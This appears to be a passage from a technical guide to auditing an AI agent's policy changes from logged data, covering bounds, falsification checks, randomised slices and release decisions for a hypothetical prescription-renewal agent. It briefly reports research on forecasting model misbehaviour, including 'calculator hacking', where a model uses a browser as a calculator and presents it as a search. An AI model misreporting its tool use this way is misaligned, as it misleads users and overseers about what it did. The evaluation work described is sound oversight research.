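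Cornish and colleagues also had to cap every measurement, because the bounds need a lowest and a highest possible value. They set the caps at the 20th and 80th percentiles of the held-out data. This narrows the bounds but hides errors that affect only extreme values, which may be the errors an auditor of harm cares about most. A yes-or-no harm score needs no cap because it is always 0 or 1.

Researchers can apply the same logic to the scientific equations behind a simulator. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) considers all simulators that depart from a set of equations by at most a chosen amount. If none of them fits the data, the equations must be wrong by more than that amount. For patients unlike any in the data, the simulators that fit give a range of answers. An auditor can see how much a conclusion relies on the equations by increasing the permitted departure and measuring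 how much the range widens.

### When a close match misleads

Checking a simulator by comparing its output directly with the logs, without using the bounds, can accept a wrong simulator and reject a correct one. Cornish and colleagues give the example of a fleet of cars in which hard braking stops cars with new brake pads but sends those with old pads into a skid. The drivers know how old their pads are, so only those with new pads brake hard, and the data do not record the age of the pads. A simulator that treats every car as if its pads were new will therefore match the data perfectly, while one that correctly simulates the whole fleet will appear to be wrong.

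The same thing happens in the earlier example of the unlogged phone call. The log shows a 4.5% rate of hospital stays after a referral, but the true rate if everyone were referred is 2.8%. A direct comparison would therefore favour a simulator that predicts 4.5% over a correct one. The bounds on the true rate are wide, from 1.2% to 75.2%, because the clinician referred only 26% of the patients. Both predictions fall within them, so the bounds give no valid grounds for rejecting either simulator.

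Cornish and colleagues found similar cases in the Pulse data. When they compared bicarbonate in two groups of patients, the test refuted the simulator only in the group where the simulated averages were closer to the logged ones. For glucose, two groups had almost identical pairs of histograms of simulated and real readings, but the test refuted the simulator in only one group. The result depends on the share of episodes that matched the actions as well as on the gap between simulation and data. A small gap can be enough to refute a simulator if 95% of episodes match, but if 20% match, a large gap may occur even when the simulator is correct.

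### Replaying the old agent

The auditor can also check a method by using it to estimate the logged policy's harm rate, which is already known. If a simulator runs the old renewal agent and does not produce about 2,000 hospital stays per 100,000 patients, something is wrong with the simulator.

Using importance sampling to estimate the logging policy's own rate doesn't test for errors, because every weight is 1 and the estimate automatically equals the logged rate. The auditor can instead check that the weights for the new policy average about 1. In the renewal logs, 60,000 weights of 1 and 2,000 weights of 20 add up to 100,000, the number of logged cases, so the average is 1. If the log wrongly listed the probability of a referral as 10% instead of 5%, the referrals would have weights of only 10 and the average would be 0.8.

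*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) ranks checks on simulators by difficulty. The easiest is matching the overall distribution of outcomes, which a simulator can do through errors that cancel out. For example, a simulator gets the renewal agent's total right if it predicts 1,000 hospital stays among patients with a recent blood test and 1,000 among the others, when the real numbers are 600 and 1,400. Matching the outcomes in each subgroup is harder, and predicting each person's observed outcome is harder still. But Laudy points out that even a simulator that predicts every observed outcome perfectly can be completely wrong about what would have happened under the action each person did not receive.

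OpenAI has used a replay to find faults in its own forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply, have a new model write another, and count how often the new model misbehaves. One such misbehavior is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

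To find the cause of the errors, researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any gap had to come from the simulation, such as tools that behaved differently from the real ones. Simulation error was the main source of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. An auditor can run the same check before a release by replaying the old agent on its own logs.

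Agents that use many tools are harder to replay. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test on coding agents in which a second language model imitated the tools. At first, another model could nearly always tell simulated episodes from real ones. It did little better than chance once the imitator had the code repository, a database of past tool responses and the original episode. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in simulation then roughly matched its real ones. But access to the original episode probably helps most when the agent repeats its original actions, so this replay may be easier than simulating a different agent.

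### Forecasting an update that has already happened

Operators change their agents often, and an auditor can use each past update to test the method. The auditor estimates from the logs before the update how the update would change the harm rate, then compares the estimate with the change that occurred. Unlike a replay, this tests the method's prediction for a policy that did not produce the logs.

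Williams and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. That sounds accurate, but rates often change little from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues therefore also tested the simplest possible forecast, that every rate would stay the same:

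| Kinds of misbehaviour | Number | Simulation closer than "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 11 | 8 |
| Rate changed by less | 9 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 11 |

Overall, the simulation was not significantly better than assuming no change (p = 0.66). It was more useful when rates changed substantially, correctly predicting the direction of large changes across releases in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a standard set of difficult prompts. An auditor should also compare a method's estimates with an assumption of no change, because a method that always predicts no change will pass most tests based on minor updates.

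The same automated grader labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so any misbehaviour that it cannot recognise would be missing from both sets of labels, and the forecast would look accurate. The method also cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

The choice of update also matters for the renewal agent. If last year's update only reworded the questions, a correct forecast of its effect is little evidence that estimates about referrals are accurate. If the update took effect just before winter, the season, as well as the update, may have changed the number of hospital stays.

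An outside auditor may not have the operator's logs, but a public collection of data can support a rough check on the operator's claims, at least for chatbots. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI data.

### Comparing with a randomised slice

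The most direct test is to let the new policy handle a small, randomly chosen share of requests and compare the result with the estimate. Because the assignment is random, no hidden cause can influence which policy handles a request. The sample may be too small or too narrow to replace the estimate, but it can still show that the estimate is wrong.

Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation*, turn this into a procedure for the case where a trial covers only some groups and the auditor needs an answer for others. Suppose the operator is willing to randomise referrals for patients near a clinic, but not for remote ones. The auditor has several estimates from the logs, made with different methods or data, and

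1. compares each estimate with the trial's result for patients near a clinic,
2. discards any estimate that differs by more than chance can explain, and
3. reports, for remote patients, a range wide enough to contain the confidence intervals of all the remaining estimates.

With enough data, the range contains the true effect with the chosen confidence if at least one of the original estimates is right for both groups. The procedure does not average the remaining estimates, because some may be wrong and have passed only for lack of data.

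Hussain and colleagues tested this procedure on a large American trial of hormone therapy after menopause and an observational study that ran alongside it. They created biased versions of the observational study, hid the trial's results for some groups of women, and tried to recover those results in 1,184 tests. The procedure kept the unbiased version 99% of the time. Its ranges were about a fifth as wide as the ranges from keeping every version, yet they contained the trial's estimate more often, 45% of the time against 39%. The ranges from a standard meta-analysis, which averages all the versions, contained it only 3% of the time.

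A figure of 45% is still low for ranges meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time. Always choosing the unbiased version gave 44%. The low figures may be partly because the trial's estimates for small groups are imprecise, so a range can contain the true effect but miss the trial's estimate.

The procedure can also reject a good estimate if the people in the trial differ from those in the logs in a way that changes the effect. The last step always relies on an assumption. For example, if an unlogged phone call affected only decisions about remote patients, an estimate could pass the test for patients near a clinic and be badly wrong for the others.

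Slow harms need extra care because follow-up may end before they appear. *Benchmarking Observational Studies with Experimental Data under Right-Censoring* (2024) covers how to compare observational studies with experimental data when this happens.

Estimates from ordinary records agree with trials more often in some fields than in others. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, cites reviews from medicine in which well-designed observational studies and trials gave similar results. In advertising, common methods often failed to measure the true effect. An auditor of a new kind of agent has no such comparisons to rely on, which makes a randomised slice more valuable.

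### Outcomes that the policy cannot change

An auditor can also estimate an effect that must be zero, which researchers call a negative control. If the estimate is clearly not zero, it reflects some other difference between patients rather than an effect of the policy. For example, Kalimouttou and colleagues checked whether their vasopressin rule seemed to affect whether patients died in an odd or even time block.

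For the renewal agent, a good choice is hospital stays in the year before the request, since nothing the agent does now can affect them. In the phone-call example, suppose that 30% of the patients who sound unwell had such a stay, and 5% of those who sound well:

| | Referred | Renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who sound unwell | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who sound well | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Hospital stay in the previous year | 380 (14.6%) | 620 (8.4%) |

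If a referral appears to have raised the risk of a hospital stay that had already happened, the auditor learns that the two groups differed from the start, even without knowing anything about the phone call. The check works only if the analysis has not already adjusted for earlier hospital stays. It also misses any hidden cause unrelated to those stays. For example, patients who sounded unwell because of something that began last week might have the same history of hospital stays as everyone else.

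A related check uses two periods in which the same version of the agent was running. The auditor labels one period as the old policy and the other as the new one, then estimates the effect of the "switch". A clear effect would show that something other than the policy changed between the periods, such as the mix of patients or how hospitals reported admissions.

### Two routes to the same average

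If the auditor has reconstructed individual episodes under the new policy, their average harm should agree with a direct estimate of that policy's harm. This holds whichever noise model the auditor chose, so a clear disagreement points to a programming mistake, wrong transition probabilities or a faulty direct estimate.

The check is useful only if the direct estimate does not rely on the same model of the environment. The simulation in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis experiment did rely on the same model. Importance sampling is a better comparison, but two estimates from the same logs can still both be wrong because of a fault in those logs.

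### What none of these checks can settle

Every check so far compares an estimate with something observed or observable. No such comparison can show which noise model is correct, because noise models differ only in how they pair a person's actual outcome with their counterfactual one.

Laudy gives an example with two simulators of a treatment that raises a health score from 5 to 6 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of 2 with or without treatment. In the first simulator, people who do well with the treatment usually do well without it (a correlation of 0.9). In the second, they tend to do badly without it (−0.5):

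| | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Average benefit | 1 | 1 |
| Share who do better with treatment | 87% | 61% |
| Share who do worse with treatment | 13% | 39% |

The two simulators would perform identically in any replay, backtest or randomised trial. A user of the first might recommend the treatment to everyone, while a user of the second would worry about the two in five people it makes worse off. Laudy puts the maximum share of people harmed at 40%, but this limit holds only for one family of noise models. If we allow any pairing of outcomes, up to 80% could do slightly worse while the rest do much better.

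The checks in this section also cannot show which of the two noise models for the renewal patient is correct, even if an audit passes all of them. Laudy suggests repeating the simulation with independent noise for each action to see how much the answer changes. This measures how much the answer depends on the noise assumption, but does not test whether the assumption is true.

### How easily a wrong estimate passes

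A check has little value if a seriously wrong estimate would usually pass it. The chance that a test detects an error is its power. For a comparison with a randomised slice at the usual 5% level, Hussain and colleagues give it as

$$1-\Phi\Big(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}+1.96\Big)+\Phi\Big(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}-1.96\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the error, $\sigma$ is the standard error of the difference between the estimate and the slice, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

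Suppose the auditor estimates a 1% rate of hospital stays under the new renewal policy, but the true rate is 2%, so the switch would achieve nothing. If we ignore the uncertainty in the estimate itself, the formula gives:

| Requests that the new policy handles | Chance of detecting the error |
|---|---|
| 300 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 89% |

With 300 requests, the wrong estimate would pass about three times out of four. Even if 3 of the 300 patients went to hospital, exactly matching the estimated rate of 1%, the true rate could easily be as high as 2.6%, which is worse than the old policy's.

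Tests based on Manski's bounds also need a lot of data. Cornish and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which makes almost no assumptions but is very cautious. Refuting the simulator that predicts 1% when the lower limit is 2.8% would require about 5,700 comparable episodes with this inequality, and could require about 17,000 if this were one of 1,442 hypotheses. When they replaced the inequality with the bootstrap, which is approximate, the number of rejections in the Pulse study rose from 85 to 281. An exact binomial limit would usually need only a few hundred episodes for a single yes-or-no harm.

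One remedy is for the auditor to accept an estimate only if the data rule out an error larger than some tolerance, rather than accepting it unless the data contradict it. Regulators do this when deciding whether a generic drug works as well as the original. The approach is feasible for the average over everyone in the randomised slice if the slice is large enough.

Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* that no test can confirm that an estimate is close to the truth for every kind of patient, unless the auditor assumes that its error changes smoothly from one kind of patient to the next. Without that assumption, there could always be a very large error for a group too small to show up in the experiment. If one patient in 1,000 has a rare kidney disease that makes the estimate badly wrong, an experiment on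 a slice of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of including no such patient. For the same reason, an experiment can establish a minimum strength for hidden confounding but not a maximum.

Fawkes and colleagues add a smoothness assumption and calculate intervals for the effect on each kind of patient. In simulations designed to satisfy the assumption, intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so only 79% of the time.

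An auditor can also measure how well a whole set of checks detects errors by deliberately adding an error to the estimate. For example, the auditor could halve every predicted risk, run the same checks on the altered estimate, and see whether any of them fails. If none does, the original estimate's passing those checks is no evidence against an error of that size. The audit report should state the smallest error that each check would probably have caught.

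Passing a test is also weaker evidence if the operator kept adjusting the simulator until it passed, because the simulator has then been fitted to the tests and may still be wrong about everything else. Cornish and colleagues chose their hypotheses on one set of patients and tested them on another. An auditor can extend this by withholding some logs, and ideally one past update, from the people who build the simulator, and testing the simulator on them only once.

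## Using the estimate in a safety decision

An estimate that has passed its checks may be good enough for one decision and too weak for another. If a rough reconstruction sends a clinician to the wrong chart, the clinician will notice. If an auditor wrongly tells an operator that a policy is safe for 100,000 patients, the patients will find out first. Each use therefore needs different evidence:

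| Use | Evidence it needs | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing episodes for expert review | Reconstructions under one stated noise model | A clinician reads the wrong charts |
| Ranking candidates for direct testing | Estimates in the right order, even if their values are off | The safest candidate waits, or never gets a test |
| Rejecting a policy | A lower limit on harm above the current rate, for everyone or for one group | Patients stay on a more harmful policy |
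| Setting the size of a first release | An upper limit on harm and a tolerable number of extra harms | The first release harms more people than planned |
| Attributing blame for an incident | Bounds that hold under every noise model, and a baseline chosen in advance | Someone wrongly takes or escapes the blame |
| Clearing a policy for full release | An upper limit below the current rate, an allowance for hidden causes, checks able to catch a serious error, and a live test | The policy harms people at full scale |

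The same log can support blame in one case but not in another. Suppose 12 of the 20 referred patients who went to hospital lived near a clinic and 8 did not. For a patient near a clinic who went to hospital after a renewal, the chance that a referral would have kept them out of hospital was at least 81% under every noise model. Allowing for sampling error lowers that limit to about 68%, which still meets the "more likely than not" standard. For a remote patient the range is 0% to 100%, so the log is not enough to settle the complaint. In the case of the patient near a clinic, a court would still have to decide whether the operator had breached a duty.

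### Why rejecting and clearing go wrong differently

An auditor can reject a policy after finding one group that it clearly harms, but to approve the policy, the auditor has to rule out serious harm in every group, including kinds of harm that the score doesn't measure.

Which error is worse also depends on what happens next. If a log-based filter passes a bad policy on to a live test, the test can still reveal the problem. If the filter discards a good policy, nobody runs it, so nobody discovers the mistake. At the final decision, wrongly clearing a policy becomes the worse error, because no further test can catch the mistake before the policy is used on patients. Wrongly refusing a policy is still harmful, because the old one continues to harm patients.

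Capping large importance weights can therefore be cautious when the score is a reward, because it makes good policies look bad, but reckless when the score is harm, because it makes dangerous policies look safe.

### Filtering before live tests at Criteo and Adyen

*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) uses data from 39 live tests at Criteo, an advertising company. In each test, some users saw product recommendations from the current system and others saw recommendations from a new one. The researchers estimated the change in clicks from the current system's logs alone, then compared this estimate with the change in the live test.

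Uncapped importance weights were too noisy to support any decision, so they capped the weights at 100 and tried three ways of making up for what the cap removed:

| Method | Correlation with live results | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Capped weights only | −0.15 | 64% |
| Rescaled once for the whole log | 0.24 | 33% |
| Rescaled within groups of similar cases | 0.36 | 28% |
| Rescaled for each case | 0.49 | 16% |

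Rescaling the whole log at once can give a misleading estimate when the cap affects some users more than others. In an example from the paper, registered customers are 10% of users and already the most valuable. A new system does better with them, but the cap removes 30% of their weight. The estimate for the new system is then 1.8, below the old system's 1.9, even though the new system's true value is 2.1.

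Even with the best method, only 56% of the predicted improvements were real. Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, reports closer agreement between estimates and live results. Adyen, a payment processor, adjusts the details of payment requests to make banks more likely to approve them. In every week of a year of live tests, importance-sampling estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the live results. The correlation was negative for a fitted prediction model and close to zero for the doubly robust estimator. Egg suspects that the prediction model caused both poor results. But a doubly robust estimate with correct action probabilities should stay unbiased even when the predictions are poor, so this explanation may be incomplete.

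Adyen had two advantages that an auditor may lack. Its system already made some choices at random, which supplied the action probabilities, and it had an enormous number of payments. It took about a million transactions for most of the noise in the estimates to disappear. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimates were the right size, and Egg gives no figures for their average error.

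Both papers support using estimates from logs to filter changes before a live test. Egg calls the estimates a "prerequisite" for live tests, not a replacement, and notes that 58% of the live tests in one review at Adyen had been flat or inconclusive. Neither paper's comparison can show how many good changes a filter would discard, because both cover only changes that reached a live test. A lenient filter is also harder to justify when a change could harm people. Gilotte and colleagues treat a wrong prediction of success as a minor error because its effects end with the test, but a bad renewal policy would put patients in hospital during the test.

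Thin coverage is a reason to test a candidate carefully rather than reject it. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a filter that rejected every candidate with a low effective sample size would have discarded the best honest player along with the policies that gamed their score.

### One audit from log to decision

Suppose the renewal agent's log covers 50 weeks, with 2,000 requests a week. Before seeing any estimate, the auditor and the operator agree on a rule. The operator may start the new policy on a small scale if the 95% interval for its harm rate lies below the old policy's rate of 2%, even after allowing for a hidden cause with $\Gamma=1.5$. The operator may not use it for any group whose interval lies entirely above the current rate.

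The first step is to check the log. The old agent was supposed to refer a random 5% of the 40,000 patients with an old blood test, and it referred 2,000. The importance weights add up to 100,000, as they should. No person could change the agent's decisions. Hospital records for all the referred patients and a random sample of the others show no hospital stays missing from the log.

The estimate is 1.0%, with an interval from 0.8% to 1.2% and an effective sample size of 11,600. Because the referrals were random, no hidden cause should have influenced them, but the randomising software could have had a fault. With $\Gamma=1.5$, each referred patient could stand for 14 to 30 people instead of 20. Together with sampling error, this widens the interval to 0.8%–1.5%. The policy would fail the rule only if $\Gamma$ were about 2.3 or more.

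The auditor then runs falsification checks. In the year before their request, 8.3% of the referred patients and 8.0% of the others had been in hospital, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This check would probably have detected a difference of two percentage points. The auditor also applies the method to an earlier update, after which the harm rate fell from 2.6% to 2.0%. The forecast from the older logs was 2.1%, much closer to the actual rate than the 2.6% expected if nothing had changed.

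The change fails the rule for remote patients. Of the 250 remote patients whom the old agent referred, 8 went to hospital, a rate of 3.2% with an interval from 1.4% to 6.2%. The current rate for remote patients is 1%. The auditor therefore rejects the change for them and approves a first release for patients near a clinic. The auditor can also use the logs to evaluate this amended policy, and estimates its overall rate at 0.9%.

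Now change one figure. Suppose the old agent had referred a random 1 in 400 of the patients with an old test, instead of 1 in 20:

| | 1 in 20 referred | 1 in 400 referred |
|---|---|---|
| Referred patients | 2,000 | 100 |
| Hospital stays among them | 20 | 1 |
| Estimated rate under the new policy | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Effective sample size | 11,600 | about 620 |
| 95% interval | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.8% |
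| Range with $\Gamma=1.5$ | 0.8% to 1.5% | 0.6% to 3.9% |
| Decision | Start with patients near a clinic | Do not start; collect more referrals |

The estimate is the same, but the decision reverses because the new policy could now be worse than the old one. The auditor would also probably miss the danger to remote patients, because only 12 or 13 of them would have had a referral, and there is about a two-in-three chance that none of those would have gone to hospital.

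### How large the first release should be

Let $u$ be the highest plausible rate of harm under the new policy, $r$ the current rate, and $H$ the number of extra harms that the operator could accept. If $u$ is greater than $r$, the new policy should handle at most

$$N=\frac{H}{u-r}$$

patients at first. In the log with 100 referrals, the rate for patients with an old test could be as high as 5.5% after a referral, against about 3.6% now. An operator that could accept five extra hospital stays should refer no more than about 260 additional patients while collecting more data.

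In the log with 2,000 referrals, $u$ is below $r$ for patients near a clinic, so the formula sets no limit on the size of the live test. The size depends instead on how many patients the operator needs to detect a mistake. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) notes that off-policy methods can make live tests more efficient, though it still treats the live test as the gold standard.

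For the renewal agent, most of the gain comes from leaving out patients whom both policies treat alike. If the amended policy makes no difference, a test on 300 requests of every kind would detect this about 28% of the time. A test on 300 patients who are near a clinic and have an old blood test would detect it about 81% of the time, and one on 400 such patients about 91%. Among those 400, the operator would expect about 3 hospital stays if the estimate is right and about 15 if the switch makes no difference. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) likewise uses estimates from old data to plan an experiment.

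The operator should also spread the release over several weeks. If the new policy handles a tenth of these patients, clinicians will receive about 105 referrals a week instead of 40, and the 400 will take six weeks to arrive. If all 400 arrived in one week, the results might reflect long waits more than the effect of the referrals.

### Should falsification checks come first?

The best reason to check first is that some serious errors are easy to find. Adding up the weights, for example, takes minutes and can reveal a wrongly logged referral probability. It is also harder to check honestly later, because by then everyone knows which result would be convenient.

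Errors can make an alarming estimate useless as well. OpenAI says occasional large errors make its method of replaying old conversations less trustworthy for deployment decisions. When the method predicts a big rise in some misbehaviour, the developers can't be sure whether the rise is real or caused by a fault in the simulation.

But checks take time, and the old policy stays in use until they finish. The six-week release might need another eight weeks for hospital stays to appear. If the estimate is right, waiting leads to about 20 avoidable stays a week, or nearly 300 over the 14 weeks. More checks also bring more false alarms. If ten independent checks each wrongly reject a correct estimate 5% of the time, a correct estimate has a 40% chance of failing at least one.

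Passing a weak check can give false confidence in an estimate. Suppose half of the estimates that predict a policy will halve a 2% harm rate are wrong, and those policies don't reduce the rate at all. A live test on 300 requests catches such an error 24% of the time, and 44% of the estimates that pass it will still be wrong. With a test on 2,000 requests, about 10% of the estimates that pass will be wrong.

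A sensible compromise is to require the quick checks before anyone sees the estimate and to make the slow live test the first stage of the release. The live test then adds little delay beyond what a cautious release would need.

### What the audit report should state

Another auditor should be able to get the same answer from the same log and find the exact choice to dispute. For this the report needs to give:

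- the two policies, including model versions, prompts and filters, and whether the question concerns an average, a group or a single episode
- the harm score, the length of follow-up, the baseline and any facts held fixed
- the dates of the log, the number of episodes, every exclusion and every system change during that period
- the source of the action probabilities and the results of the log checks
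- the estimator, any cap on the weights, the effective sample size and the method for the interval
- the value and definition of $\Gamma$, the reason for choosing it, and the value at which the decision would change
- the noise model or bounds behind any claim about one person
- every falsification check, including failures, with the smallest error it would probably have caught
- the number of policies, harm scores and estimators that the auditor tried
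- the decision rule, the date when the parties fixed it, and the code with its random seeds

The dates matter because rates drift even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The number of policies matters because, when many are compared, the one with the lowest estimate will look safer than it is. Among 20 equally safe policies with independent errors, the difference will average almost two standard errors.

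Williams and colleagues also freeze the grading instructions before release and suggest publishing both the forecast and the result. An auditor who did the same would build a record that readers could use to judge the next estimate.

Privacy makes it difficult for outsiders to repeat the analysis. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally cannot see real user conversations. For the renewal agent, an outsider could recalculate the main estimate from a short table of patient counts, but couldn't check that the counts were right. One solution is to let outsiders work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. The pilot provides a secure on-site environment and sets rules for disputes and publication.

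### A place in release reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

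The tests run before staff use a new model include replaying records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to measure how the model tends to behave. Replaying uses logs, but it differs from estimating harm by reweighting logged outcomes, which 日本時事新聞 does not report OpenAI doing. Reweighted estimates could still be part of the evidence in a review, or in the systemic risk assessments that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes for its deployed models.

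The estimate and the log checks could also support a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In a safety case for the renewal agent, the claim might be that the amended policy causes fewer hospital stays than the old one. The estimate would support that claim, and the log checks would support the assumption that referrals were random. Harms too rare to appear in the log would need separate evidence.

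Changes to safeguards may suit these methods better than changes to a whole model, because a safeguard often has only two actions. For example, Codex staff users normally have to use Auto-Review, which judges risky-looking operations and either allows them or sends them back to the user. To estimate the effect of a stricter version, an operator could send back a small random share of the operations that the current version allows. This would carry little risk. The operator could test a looser version only by allowing some operations that the current version considers dangerous, which may risk the harm that the safeguard is meant to prevent.
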